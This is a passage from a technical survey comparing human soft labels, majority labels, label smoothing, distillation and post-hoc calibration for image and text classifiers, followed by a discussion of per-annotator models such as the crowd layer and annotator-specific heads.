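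This example compares the blurry photograph that split annotators 70/30 between "cat" and "dog" with a clear one that all of them called a cat. Here α is 0.1, T is 2, and the teacher's scores are invented. For the blurry photograph, the teacher gives "cat" a score of 8, "dog" 5 and each of the other eight labels 0. For the clear one, the scores are 12, 3 and 0.

| Target | Blurry: cat / dog / each other label | Clear: cat / dog / each other label |
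|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Label smoothing | 91 / 1 / 1 | 91 / 1 / 1 |
| Distillation | 73 / 16 / 1.3 | 97 / 1.1 / 0.2 |
| Human soft label | 70 / 30 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Examples with the same majority label get identical smoothed targets, because the targets depend only on that label and the smoothing parameter α. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing is the same as distillation from a teacher that gives every label equal probability on every input.

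The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the target. Replacing the majority label with a smoothed one therefore adds 0.09 to the gradient for "cat" on both photographs, which lowers the network's confidence equally. Human soft labels add 0.30 on the blurry photograph and nothing on the clear one.

Distillation targets do differ between images, but they come from patterns the teacher found in its training data. The 16% for "dog" means that this cat resembles the dogs in that data, and it may not match the share of people who would say "dog". Peterson and colleagues object that the similarities a network learns are not guaranteed to be correct.

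A teacher network can nevertheless give one class a probability of one in a thousand and another one in a million, a difference too small to measure with fifty human votes.

### What distillation and smoothing were for

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to compress large networks into smaller ones. Its argument is based on the tiny probabilities that a large network assigns to wrong classes. A picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. Similarly, one handwritten 2 may look slightly like a 3 and another slightly like a 7.

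"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. Training the same small network to also match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20 reduced its errors to 74.

In a second test, Hinton et al. removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised the constant that the network adds to its score for "3". They chose the size of that increase using the test set, which makes the result look better than it should. Still, the student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to images of other digits. Evenly spread probability could not have taught it that, so softness alone doesn't explain the benefit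 of distillation.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, expected calibration error was 0.150 with hard labels, 0.024 with smoothing and 0.021 with temperature scaling. So when calibration is measured against a single correct label per image, one well-chosen smoothing amount or temperature removes most of the miscalibration without any information about individual images.

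Smoothing also removed information useful for distillation. In their first example, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors on MNIST than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). The second teacher used dropout, another method of preventing overfitting, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. In a cleaner experiment on CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained on hard labels beat students trained directly with smoothing, while students of smoothed teachers did no better than the directly trained students and sometimes did worse.

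Müller and colleagues explain this by looking at the network's internal representation of each image, just before the final scores. Smoothing pulls all images of a category into a tight cluster at an equal distance from every other category. A cat that looks like a dog then ends up in nearly the same place as one that doesn't, so smoothing removes information needed to tell which cats look like dogs.

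### Smoothing and the ranking of errors

A system that passes its least certain cases to a person needs to be less certain when it is wrong than when it is right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires confidence to match accuracy on average.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks with different amounts of smoothing to classify ImageNet photographs and to label every pixel in street scenes. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy slightly, but it consistently made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the effect grew with more smoothing. When at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet predictions could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

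Their explanation starts from the gradients. Let p be the true probability of the label that the network currently ranks first. Compared with training on the unsmoothed distribution, smoothing adds

α (p − 1/K)

to the gradient for that label's score. With ten labels and α = 0.1, this is 0.09 if the prediction is certainly right and −0.01 if it is certainly wrong. Smoothing thus pushes down the top score of correct predictions and slightly raises that of wrong ones. A network that fitted every item perfectly would keep the right ranking, since smoothing the true distributions doesn't change their order. Real networks fit some items badly, and those are the ones on which they stay too confident.

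To test this, Xia and colleagues added about 51,000 sketches to 40,000 ImageNet photographs, having trained only on photographs. They then looked at the tenth of predictions in which each network was most confident:

| Smoothing α | Errors among 9,088 accepted predictions | Of which on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 549 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 |

A correction after training repairs much of the harm by dividing each item's scores by their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence. This helped the smoothed networks a great deal but the others hardly at all.

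These experiments measured errors against single correct labels rather than annotators' disagreement, but the results are consistent with the CIFAR-10H comparison by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, in which label smoothing was worse than plain majority labels at identifying disputed images.

### Digits relabelled by 480 people

Pavlovic and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting wrong ones.

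The study used about 3,000 MNIST digits and 2,500 synthetic ones from Ambiguous-MNIST. One network had blended pairs of digits to make the synthetic images, and another had supplied their label probabilities. The images were chosen to cover all difficulties, so the set has far more hard cases than ordinary MNIST. The 480 annotators, from France, Germany and the United States, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. About six people labeled each image.

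The soft labels give each "yes" a weight of 1 and each "unsure" a weight of one half. Each person's weights are rescaled to sum to one, then averaged across people. For example, someone who answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributes 67% to 7 and 33% to 1. An eleventh label covers images that an annotator rejected for every digit. Counting "unsure" as a full vote gave similar results.

The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones. Annotators were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images and 19% of the synthetic ones.

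Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks, six times each, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. Moving from original to new majority labels shows the effect of correcting labels, while moving from majority to soft labels shows the effect of keeping the split in votes. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across the three networks in percentage points, with accuracy measured against the new majority labels.

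| Test images | Correcting the majority label | Then using the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undisputed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, undisputed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, whose labels were already good, relabelling did almost nothing and soft labels produced nearly all of the small gain. On undisputed synthetic digits, relabelling alone produced 56–79% of the gain. If human soft labels had been compared only with the original labels, all of that gain would have seemed to come from softness. The test sets are small, though, and only about 75 of the synthetic test images were undisputed. One image therefore changes accuracy on that subset by more than a percentage point, and repeating the training six times doesn't add test images.

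The effect on the match with annotators was larger. These are the KL divergences from the human soft labels for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks:

| Test images | Original labels | New majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undisputed | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, disputed | 2.214 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Synthetic, undisputed | 0.529 | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Synthetic, disputed | 1.612 | 0.905 | 0.479 |

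Soft labels improved the match to human labels only where people disagreed. The improvement was smaller on scores other than KL divergence. On disputed MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence fell by 60%, while its Brier score fell by a third, from 0.281 to 0.189.

On the disputed synthetic digits, networks trained on the model's probabilities as soft labels reached 77–88% accuracy against the model's labels, but only 54–56% against human labels. Their confidence also barely tracked human uncertainty. For one network, the correlation between its confidence in an image late in training and the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" was −0.10, compared with −0.38 after training on majority labels and −0.72 after training on human soft labels.

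This result counts against one set of model-made labels, not distillation in general. In a third of those labels, the most probable digit differed from the one people chose, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of misjudged uncertainty. A teacher trained on the new majority labels might do much better.

Pavlovic and colleagues caution that their results come from digits and small networks and may not carry over to natural images, medical scans or language. They also conclude that six good labels per image are enough for large calibration gains. This is true of their digits, but they didn't compare six labels with fifty.

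The most important gap in the experiments is that they included no network trained with label smoothing and none calibrated after training. The fall from 1.66 to 0.67 shows that soft labels from people worked better than majority labels from the same people, but not how much of the improvement a single well-chosen temperature would have achieved.

### What a fair comparison needs

Peterson and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks with mixup, which softens the targets without relying on people. Measured against the share of annotators who chose each category, the loss with mixup was 0.47 for VGG, 0.36 for DenseNet and 0.49 for PyramidNet, which is 0.04 to 0.21 higher than with human soft labels. Measured against CIFAR-10's own categories, the loss was slightly lower with mixup, at 0.20, 0.13 and 0.11 compared with 0.21, 0.17 and 0.13.

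Collins and colleagues compared human labels with label smoothing, after tuning the smoothing parameter α. When models were evaluated against CIFAR-10H, smoothing gave a lower calibration error than training on the CIFAR-10H votes (0.175 against 0.194) and a lower loss under adversarial attack, but a higher cross-entropy (1.368 against 1.293). The differences in calibration and cross-entropy were within the margin of error. The comparison was also uneven, because smoothing softened all 7,000 training labels while the human labels covered only 900.

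A fair test would train the same network on each of these targets:

| Target | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Original labels | The usual starting point |
| New majority labels | Corrected answers |
| New majority labels, then a temperature fitted to held-out votes | The right overall level of confidence |
| New majority labels with smoothing | Softness during training |
| Average shares for each majority label | Which labels people confuse |
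| Probabilities from a teacher trained on the new majority labels | Differences between images, as a network sees them |
| Each image's own shares | What people said about that image |

Adjusting the temperature takes the least compute of these controls, though Tao and colleagues didn't compare it with soft-label training. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fits a more flexible correction, isotonic regression, to both hard and soft labels. Including soft labels matters because a temperature fitted to majority labels would be an unfairly weak baseline. Using Instagram comments, Bisharat and colleagues did compare calibration with retraining.

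The soft targets should also be equally soft on average. Müller and colleagues compared smoothing and distillation by the total probability each gives to incorrect labels. For the two photographs above, the human soft labels give "cat" 70% and 100%, an average of 85%. The matching smoothed target gives it 85% on both, which requires α = 0.17 instead of 0.1. Any remaining advantage of the human labels then comes from how their uncertainty is distributed across images and classes. Another way to test this is to shuffle the human soft labels among images with the same majority label.

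The votes used for scoring should come from annotators whose labels were not used for training. Otherwise, the network may score well by learning the habits of one group of annotators. The comparison should also report entropy correlation alongside the Brier score on new images.

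## Soft labels, majority labels and calibration in language tasks

Training on the annotators' vote shares instead of the majority label raised accuracy on photographs by a point or two and improved calibration far more. These gains may not carry over to text, where projects usually have three to seven labels per item instead of fifty, often from less reliable annotators. Researchers have compared the two kinds of training on text for years, but until 2026 they rarely calibrated the majority-trained model after training, which is the easiest way to improve its calibration.

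### Early comparisons on text

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, trained a network to tag each word in a tweet as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. About five crowd annotators had tagged each word, and their tags matched the reference only 68% of the time on average. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Training labels | Accuracy against reference tags | Cross-entropy against the crowd | Entropy correlation with the crowd |
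|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tags | 89.2% | 3.34 | 0.41 |
| Majority label | 77.9% | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| Soft label | 80.0% | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Soft labels beat majority labels made from the same votes on all three measures. The reference tags gave by far the best accuracy but the worst match to the crowd, so the better target depends on whether the goal is to predict the correct tag or the crowd's answers.

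For the soft labels in the table, Uma and colleagues made each tag's probability proportional to exp(n), where n is its number of votes, instead of using plain vote shares. With 12 tags and a vote of three to two, the leading tag gets 54%, the runner-up 20%, and each of the other ten about 3%. This helped because, for 11% of the words, nobody in the crowd had chosen the reference tag, and plain shares would have given it zero probability. Accuracy was 80.0% with the exponential formula and 79.0% with plain shares. But the formula fails with large panels. If 50 annotators split 30 to 20, it gives the leading label more than 99.99%, which is practically a majority label. On CIFAR-10H, which has 50 votes per image, plain shares did better.

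Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, extended the comparison to six datasets and many more training methods. The four text datasets gave these accuracies:

| Task | Reference label | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 89.1% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Whether a phrase mentions something new | – | 90.7% | 92.9% |
| Medical relations in sentences | 84.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
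| Whether one sentence implies another | 61.4% | 60.7% | 60.9% |

The gain over majority labels was about two points on two tasks and almost nothing on the others. Uma and colleagues concluded that soft labels beat even reference labels when each item has many judgments from good annotators. Otherwise, combining soft and reference labels generally gave the best accuracy.

In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained one network with two outputs, one for the reference label and one for the soft label, minimising the sum of their losses. The outputs share most of the network, so the annotators' votes influence the features used to predict the reference label. On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy rose from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss for the soft-label output. On deciding whether a given stem belongs to a word, it rose from 73.6% to between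 75.3% and 77.1%.

The votes contain information that the reference labels lack, so Fornaciari and colleagues repeated the test with majority labels for the first output. Accuracy still rose, by less than a point on cross-validated tagging and by two to six points on stemming. But the F1 score for stemming fell with all three losses, from 58.9 to about 57 or 58. Higher accuracy with lower F1 suggests that the network was choosing the more common answer more often. They didn't measure how well either output matched the annotators.

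The study of COVID-19 vaccine tweets described earlier, in which annotators rated their own confidence, also tested its soft labels in training. Wu and colleagues used the tweets and a set of 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics:

| Training labels | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: calibration error | Topics: F1 | Topics: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
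| The same with label smoothing | 68.8 | 0.167 | 68.8 | 0.096 |
| Soft label from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft label adjusted for reliability | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

Annotators had labelled the test items with high confidence and, where there was more than one annotator, with full agreement. The table therefore shows that soft labels can help on clear cases, but it doesn't measure how well the models match people who disagree. On the topics, label smoothing improved calibration as much as the soft labels did, without using the annotators' uncertainty. Results also varied a lot between test splits, so the differences of a point or two in F1 are weak evidence.

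### Many datasets and a larger model

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, ran a much broader test of 14 training methods on six text datasets. The datasets covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, natural language inference, moral sentiment, and 11,000 requests for legal help that practising lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law. They used small language models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English data, also the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

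Soft-label training beat majority labels in 68 of 78 comparisons, counting each combination of dataset, model and score separately. Eight of its ten losses were with Llama 3, and eight were on accuracy or F1 against the majority label. So the case for soft labels is weakest when a large model only has to pick the top label. The 78 comparisons are far from independent, because several of the six scores measure nearly the same thing. In simulations, two of the scores had a correlation above 0.9 with each other.

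Treating every annotator's label as a separate training example also won 68 comparisons. With Llama 3, it did better than soft labels on two datasets, including ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair. Training the soft-label model for the same number of steps didn't close the gap. Both methods have the same gradient on average, as the calculation for photographs showed, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model can benefit from seeing one label at a time. However, this method makes the ChaosNLI training set 100 times as large.

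Training directly on the scores used for evaluation didn't beat the two simpler methods. One model trained this way learned to output zero for every tweet in a hate speech dataset where most tweets were harmless. The 14 methods did not include majority-label training followed by calibration.

### Singh and colleagues' comparison

Singh and colleagues first released their paper in November 2025 and revised it in July 2026. They kept a pretrained model fixed, used it to turn each item into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network on top. They trained this network separately on majority labels and soft labels, with ten random starts for each.

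| Dataset | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, majority | KL divergence, soft | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Disputed photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

In the paper's results, soft labels reduced KL divergence by 20% on average over the three datasets. The 32% that the paper reports as the average is the reduction on the photographs alone. The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI was statistically significant, and the small differences on the other two datasets were not.

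Singh and colleagues don't report calibrating the majority-trained model. Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first, so it couldn't have produced the accuracy gain on ChaosNLI. It could have produced some or all of the reductions in KL divergence, but the experiment can't show how much. The fixed representation also limited both models. Kohli, who fine-tuned a whole language model on the same dataset, got a KL divergence of 0.232 with majority labels, well below the 0.319 Singh and colleagues got with soft labels. On this dataset, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice between soft and majority labels.

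### From one temperature to twelve numbers

Bisharat and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in 2026, using their Instagram comments with five severity labels each. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a standard language model for classification. Given a comment and the five before it, the model predicts whether the comment is worse than mild and, if so, whether it is severe. They trained one copy on majority labels and an otherwise identical copy on the share of annotators who would answer yes to each question. They tested both on threads held out from training.

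Scores against the majority label barely separated the models. The five best of 11 systems had an average F1 over the three labels between 0.68 and 0.70. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.696, and the same model trained on majority labels scored 0.685.

They then adjusted the majority-trained model with temperature scaling, which has a single number T to fit, and with Dirichlet calibration, which takes the model's probabilities q and computes new ones:

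q′ = softmax(W log q + b)

Here W is a three-by-three matrix and b is a list of three numbers, 12 numbers in all. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero. Adding b can make one label more likely across all examples, and the off-diagonal entries of W let the probability of one label affect the score of another.

The example below applies invented adjustments to the overconfident prediction from the scoring section, for a comment that split annotators 60/40 between "moderate" and "severe". The second adjustment adds log 2 to the score for "severe", which doubles its weight relative to the other two labels.

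| Prediction | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 2.0% | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.260 |
| Temperature T = 2 | 11.0% | 75.6% | 13.4% | 0.107 |
| T = 2, with log 2 added for "severe" | 9.7% | 66.6% | 23.7% | 0.040 |

Because the map applies the same numbers to every comment, it can correct a general tendency, such as giving "severe" too little probability, but not an error specific to one comment.

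Bisharat and colleagues fitted the map by minimising the cross-entropy against the annotators' shares on one set of threads, then applied it to others. These are the Brier scores against the annotators' shares:

| Model | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With the 12-number map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
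| With the 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on vote shares, with the same map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 | 100% |

A single temperature fitted to majority labels gave 0.112 of the total improvement of 0.157, and retraining gave 0.007. Without the calibration map, the retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the majority-trained model with it. A platform that retrained on soft labels and skipped calibration would have spent more and matched its annotators less closely than one that calibrated its majority-trained model.

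The percentages depend on the floor, which is probably too low because five votes understate disagreement by about a fifth. Raising the floor to 0.086 would put the last model at about 75% instead of 70%, but the order of the steps would stay the same.

The steps in the table change both the labels used for fitting and the number of parameters. A result in the appendix helps separate the two effects. A single temperature fitted to the vote shares scored 0.161, against 0.182 for one fitted to majority labels. It also slightly beat the 12-number map fitted to majority labels. Fitting a single temperature to the vote shares thus gave about 85% of the total improvement.

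Bisharat and colleagues also tried a simple lookup that ignores the model's confidence and gives each comment the average vote shares of all comments with the same predicted label. It scored 0.154, so most of what the map learned is how annotators typically split on each predicted label. Average shares for each category gave a similar result for photographs. A more complex adjustment with about a thousand parameters scored 0.143, barely better than the map.

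### Are human votes better than softened labels?

The image experiments did not show whether human soft labels help because of the labels people gave or just because they are softer. Bisharat and colleagues included two controls, label smoothing and SORD, that soften the majority label by a fixed rule. SORD spreads probability according to distance on the scale, so a comment with the majority label "mild" always gets the target 67% mild, 24% moderate and 9% severe.

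| Training target | Brier score before the map | Brier score after the map |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| SORD | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Before calibration, SORD gave most of the improvement that vote shares did, although it uses only the majority label and the order of the scale. After calibration, all three targets made from majority labels performed almost equally, and real vote shares did better by 0.006 to 0.007.

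That small lead is real. It appeared with each of five further random starts. It also held when the researchers hid one vote per comment from both training and calibration, then scored the models against the hidden vote. The model trained on vote shares did better in all ten test splits, by 0.009 on average.

Scores differed widely between comments, which the averages don't show. The models scored 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split annotators three to two, but 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous ones. Unanimous comments are rare in these data, and models trained mostly on disagreement seldom give any label a probability close to 100%. Calibration did little to help the model predict which comments would divide people, which is a separate problem from matching their votes on average.

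### Irony, abuse, and the votes of men and women

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the steps on two more English datasets, EPIC and ConvAbuse. EPIC's labels mark whether a text is ironic, and ConvAbuse's labels rate abuse in conversations with AI systems on five levels. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each model had achieved.

| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to vote shares | Retrained on vote shares |
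|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC (irony) | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse) | 27% | 22% | 32% |

Bisharat and colleagues say that temperature scaling recovers most of the possible improvement on all three datasets, but on ConvAbuse it recovered only 27%. That was still most of what any method achieved there, since retraining reached only 32%. The map helped only on the Instagram data and was slightly harmful on ConvAbuse. With five labels it has 30 parameters to fit, and some of them may have captured noise in the training data. Retraining added three to five percentage points over the best adjustment on every dataset.

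EPIC records each annotator's gender, so the researchers could score predictions against men's and women's votes separately. Men and women called about the same share of texts ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority labels differed on 26% of the texts. Each text had few annotators of each gender, so some of those differences are probably due to chance.

| Model | Brier score, men's votes | Brier score, women's votes |
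|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| With the map | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Calibration improved the match to both men and women by about 0.07, and training on vote shares added another 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. The gap between the groups was 0.035 at the start, 0.037 after calibration and 0.038 after training on vote shares, and the last change was well within the margin of error. The model gives one prediction per text, so it can't match both groups where they differ.

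If women's votes are fewer or more divided on each text, sampling error alone would give them a worse score, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglects their views. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that irony is a low-stakes task with only two groups to compare. They conclude that closing the gap would require annotator-specific models.

### Rewarding a language model for matching the votes

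Chatbot-style models can write out their predictions, and reinforcement learning can train them to do it better. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used this method on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model reads an item and writes a probability for every label. For each item, training samples four such answers, gives each a reward, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

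r = H̃(p) × (1 − JS(q, p))

where p is the vote shares and q the written probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence of the same name, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. H̃(p) is the entropy of the votes divided by its largest possible value, and is meant to make disputed items count more. The table shows results for ChaosNLI and for the emotion dataset GoEmotions.

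| Training | ChaosNLI: distance | ChaosNLI: accuracy | GoEmotions: distance | GoEmotions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% | 0.681 | 36.1% |
| Rewarded for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% | 0.542 | 59.5% |
| Rewarded for vote shares, no weight H̃ | 0.192 | 73.6% | 0.449 | 61.1% |
| Rewarded for vote shares, with H̃ | 0.181 | 76.8% | 0.465 | 60.0% |

Rewarding vote shares roughly halved the model's distance from the annotators on ChaosNLI compared with the untrained model. The comparison with majority labels is less informative, because the model trained on them was rewarded with the probability it gave to the majority label. Suppose a model thinks "neutral" has a 60% chance of being the majority label and "entailment" 40%. Writing 60/40 gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while writing 100/0 gets 0.60. This reward therefore teaches the model to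 be certain, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training on majority labels would teach it to write 60%. That may be why the model ended up further from the annotators than before training. The paper doesn't report calibration after training.

The weight for disputed items can't do much either. Before using the rewards, the training method subtracts the average reward μ of the four answers and divides by their standard deviation σ. All four answers are about the same item and share one weight, so it cancels:

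(H̃r − H̃μ) / (H̃σ) = (r − μ) / σ

The weight matters only on items where everyone agrees, because it is zero there and the model learns nothing from them, or on items where the four rewards are almost identical. The table's last two rows come from one training run each, so the difference between them is probably mostly due to chance. On GoEmotions, the weighted version has worse distance and accuracy.

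The largest gains are on ChaosNLI, but older methods are competitive on part of it. On the pairs based on photo captions, a 2022 method listed in the paper had a distance of 0.181 and an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 0.191 and 77.5% for SHALA-LLM, though the test pairs may differ. In the paper's example of the trained model's reasoning, the model gave 50% to "neutral" for a pair on which only 17% of annotators chose that label, though this was still closer to the annotators' labels than the untrained model's 100% for "contradiction".

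### Choosing between them

A project that already runs a majority-trained model should start by calibrating it to individual votes, which can work with only one vote per item. On the Instagram comments, the 12-number map scored 0.146 whether Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one vote per comment or to all five, because the fit pools information from the whole dataset. A single temperature is safer when there are many labels or little data, and comparing the two on a held-out set will show whether the larger map is better. Measuring the result still takes several votes per test item.

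Calibration also works on models without task-specific training. Qwen3.6-27B, a language model given only the annotators' instructions and the comment with its thread, had a Brier score of 0.342. The 12-number map lowered it to 0.149, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.144 with the same map. But the lookup of average shares scored 0.154, so part of this improvement comes from knowing how annotators usually split.

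Soft-label training makes most sense when a project has kept its annotators' votes and is about to train a model anyway, since using the new target takes almost no extra work. The benefit should be larger when careful annotators give many votes per item. The model should still be calibrated afterwards. Retraining an existing model for this reason alone is harder to justify. On the Instagram comments, the two calibrated models had different top labels for 19% of comments but differed on whether a comment was severe for only 2%. Retraining gave no clear benefit on the 487 comments with a "severe" majority.

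Majority labels are still reasonable when only the top label matters, particularly with a large model, or when people nearly always agree. In the SHALA-LLM experiments, the model trained on majority labels was competitive on the least disputed ChaosNLI pairs but did much worse on the rest. When a question has a correct answer that the crowd often misses, as with the parts of speech in tweets, paying for expert labels improves accuracy far more than any way of processing the crowd's votes.

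## Modelling each annotator separately

A soft-label model gives one prediction per text, so neither calibration nor retraining closed the gap between men's and women's scores on irony. The user of an annotator-specific model can average its predictions for whichever people matter. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 papers and find three families of models. The first estimates one true label and treats differences between annotators as error, the second treats each annotator as a separate task, and the third describes each annotator with a list of numbers.

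### The crowd layer

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, introduced the crowd layer to remove disagreement, not to keep it. They assume that every item has one true label and that annotators report it with errors. Training works as follows:

1. A shared network reads the item and outputs a probability for each label.
2. For each annotator, a separate matrix turns those probabilities into a prediction of that person's answer.
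3. The loss compares each prediction with the label the person gave. Annotators who didn't label the item contribute nothing.
4. Each training step adjusts the network and the matrices together.
5. After training, the engineers delete the matrices and use the shared output as the estimate of the true label.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes each matrix as a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each answer for each true label. Suppose the shared network assigns a 70% probability that a chatbot conversation is unsafe.

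| Annotator | Says "unsafe" if the conversation is unsafe | Says "unsafe" if it is safe | Predicted chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 75.5% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 35.6% |

Now suppose both annotators answer "safe". The strict annotator rarely misses an unsafe conversation, so by Bayes' rule this answer lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 70% to 0.035/0.245, or 14%. The lenient annotator's "safe" lowers it only to 54%. These probabilities act as the training targets for the shared network. The gradient for the network's "unsafe" score is 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56 for the strict annotator's label and 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16 for the lenient one's, so the strict annotator's more informative answer has more influence.

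The 70% is the estimated probability that the conversation is truly unsafe, not the share of people who would call it unsafe. For these two annotators, the predicted share is the average of 75.5% and 35.6%, about 56%. A project that wants the human label distribution should therefore keep the layer and average its predictions across annotators.

Rodrigues and Pereira tested the layer on photographs of cats and dogs with five simulated annotators, one of whom guessed at random. They also tested it on 1,000 photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as "coast" or "street". Crowd workers had given each photograph an average of about 2.5 labels, with 69% accuracy.

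| Training method | Cats and dogs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| True labels estimated by Dawid and Skene's method | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Alternately estimating true labels and retraining | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| Crowd layer | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Actual true labels | 84.9% | 90.0% |

The crowd layer beat majority voting by 9 and 6 points. Its lead over the alternating method was smaller than the variation between runs, but the crowd layer is simpler to train. The learned matrices resembled the annotators' real patterns of error.

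Rodrigues and Pereira's matrices can hold any numbers, and a softmax turns the result into probabilities, which makes the matrices harder to interpret. They start as identity matrices, which should mean that the annotator always reports the true label, but the softmax turns a shared output of 70% into a prediction of only 60%. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) proved in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that, for the version with confusion matrices, training can recover both the annotators' confusion patterns and the true-label classifier, even when each person labels only some of the items.

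That proof doesn't help when there is no true label to recover. Each annotator's matrix is also the same for every item, so an annotator who tolerates political insults but objects to religious ones gets a matrix that averages the two habits.

### One output layer per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* drops the assumption that each text has a true label. A shared language model, BERT, turns each text into 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator, called a head, predicts that annotator's label from them. With two labels, a head has about 1,500 parameters, compared with four in a crowd-layer matrix. Because the head uses the text's features instead of a shared prediction, it can model an annotator who is strict on one topic and lenient on another. The loss sums the errors over the available labels, and the final prediction is the majority vote of all the heads.

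The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 annotators labelled each post as hate speech or not. The F1 scores below are measured against the majority label.

| Design | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one yes-or-no output per annotator | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
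| Shared model, one two-label head per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate models did worst because many annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. The heads did best, but the two shared designs can represent the same predictions, since a softmax over two scores equals a sigmoid of their difference. The 2.6-point gap between these designs must therefore come from training, and it is larger than the heads' 2.2-point lead over majority labels. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the heads, because they predict a vote of all 18 annotators, while the reference is a vote of the three or so who labelled the post.

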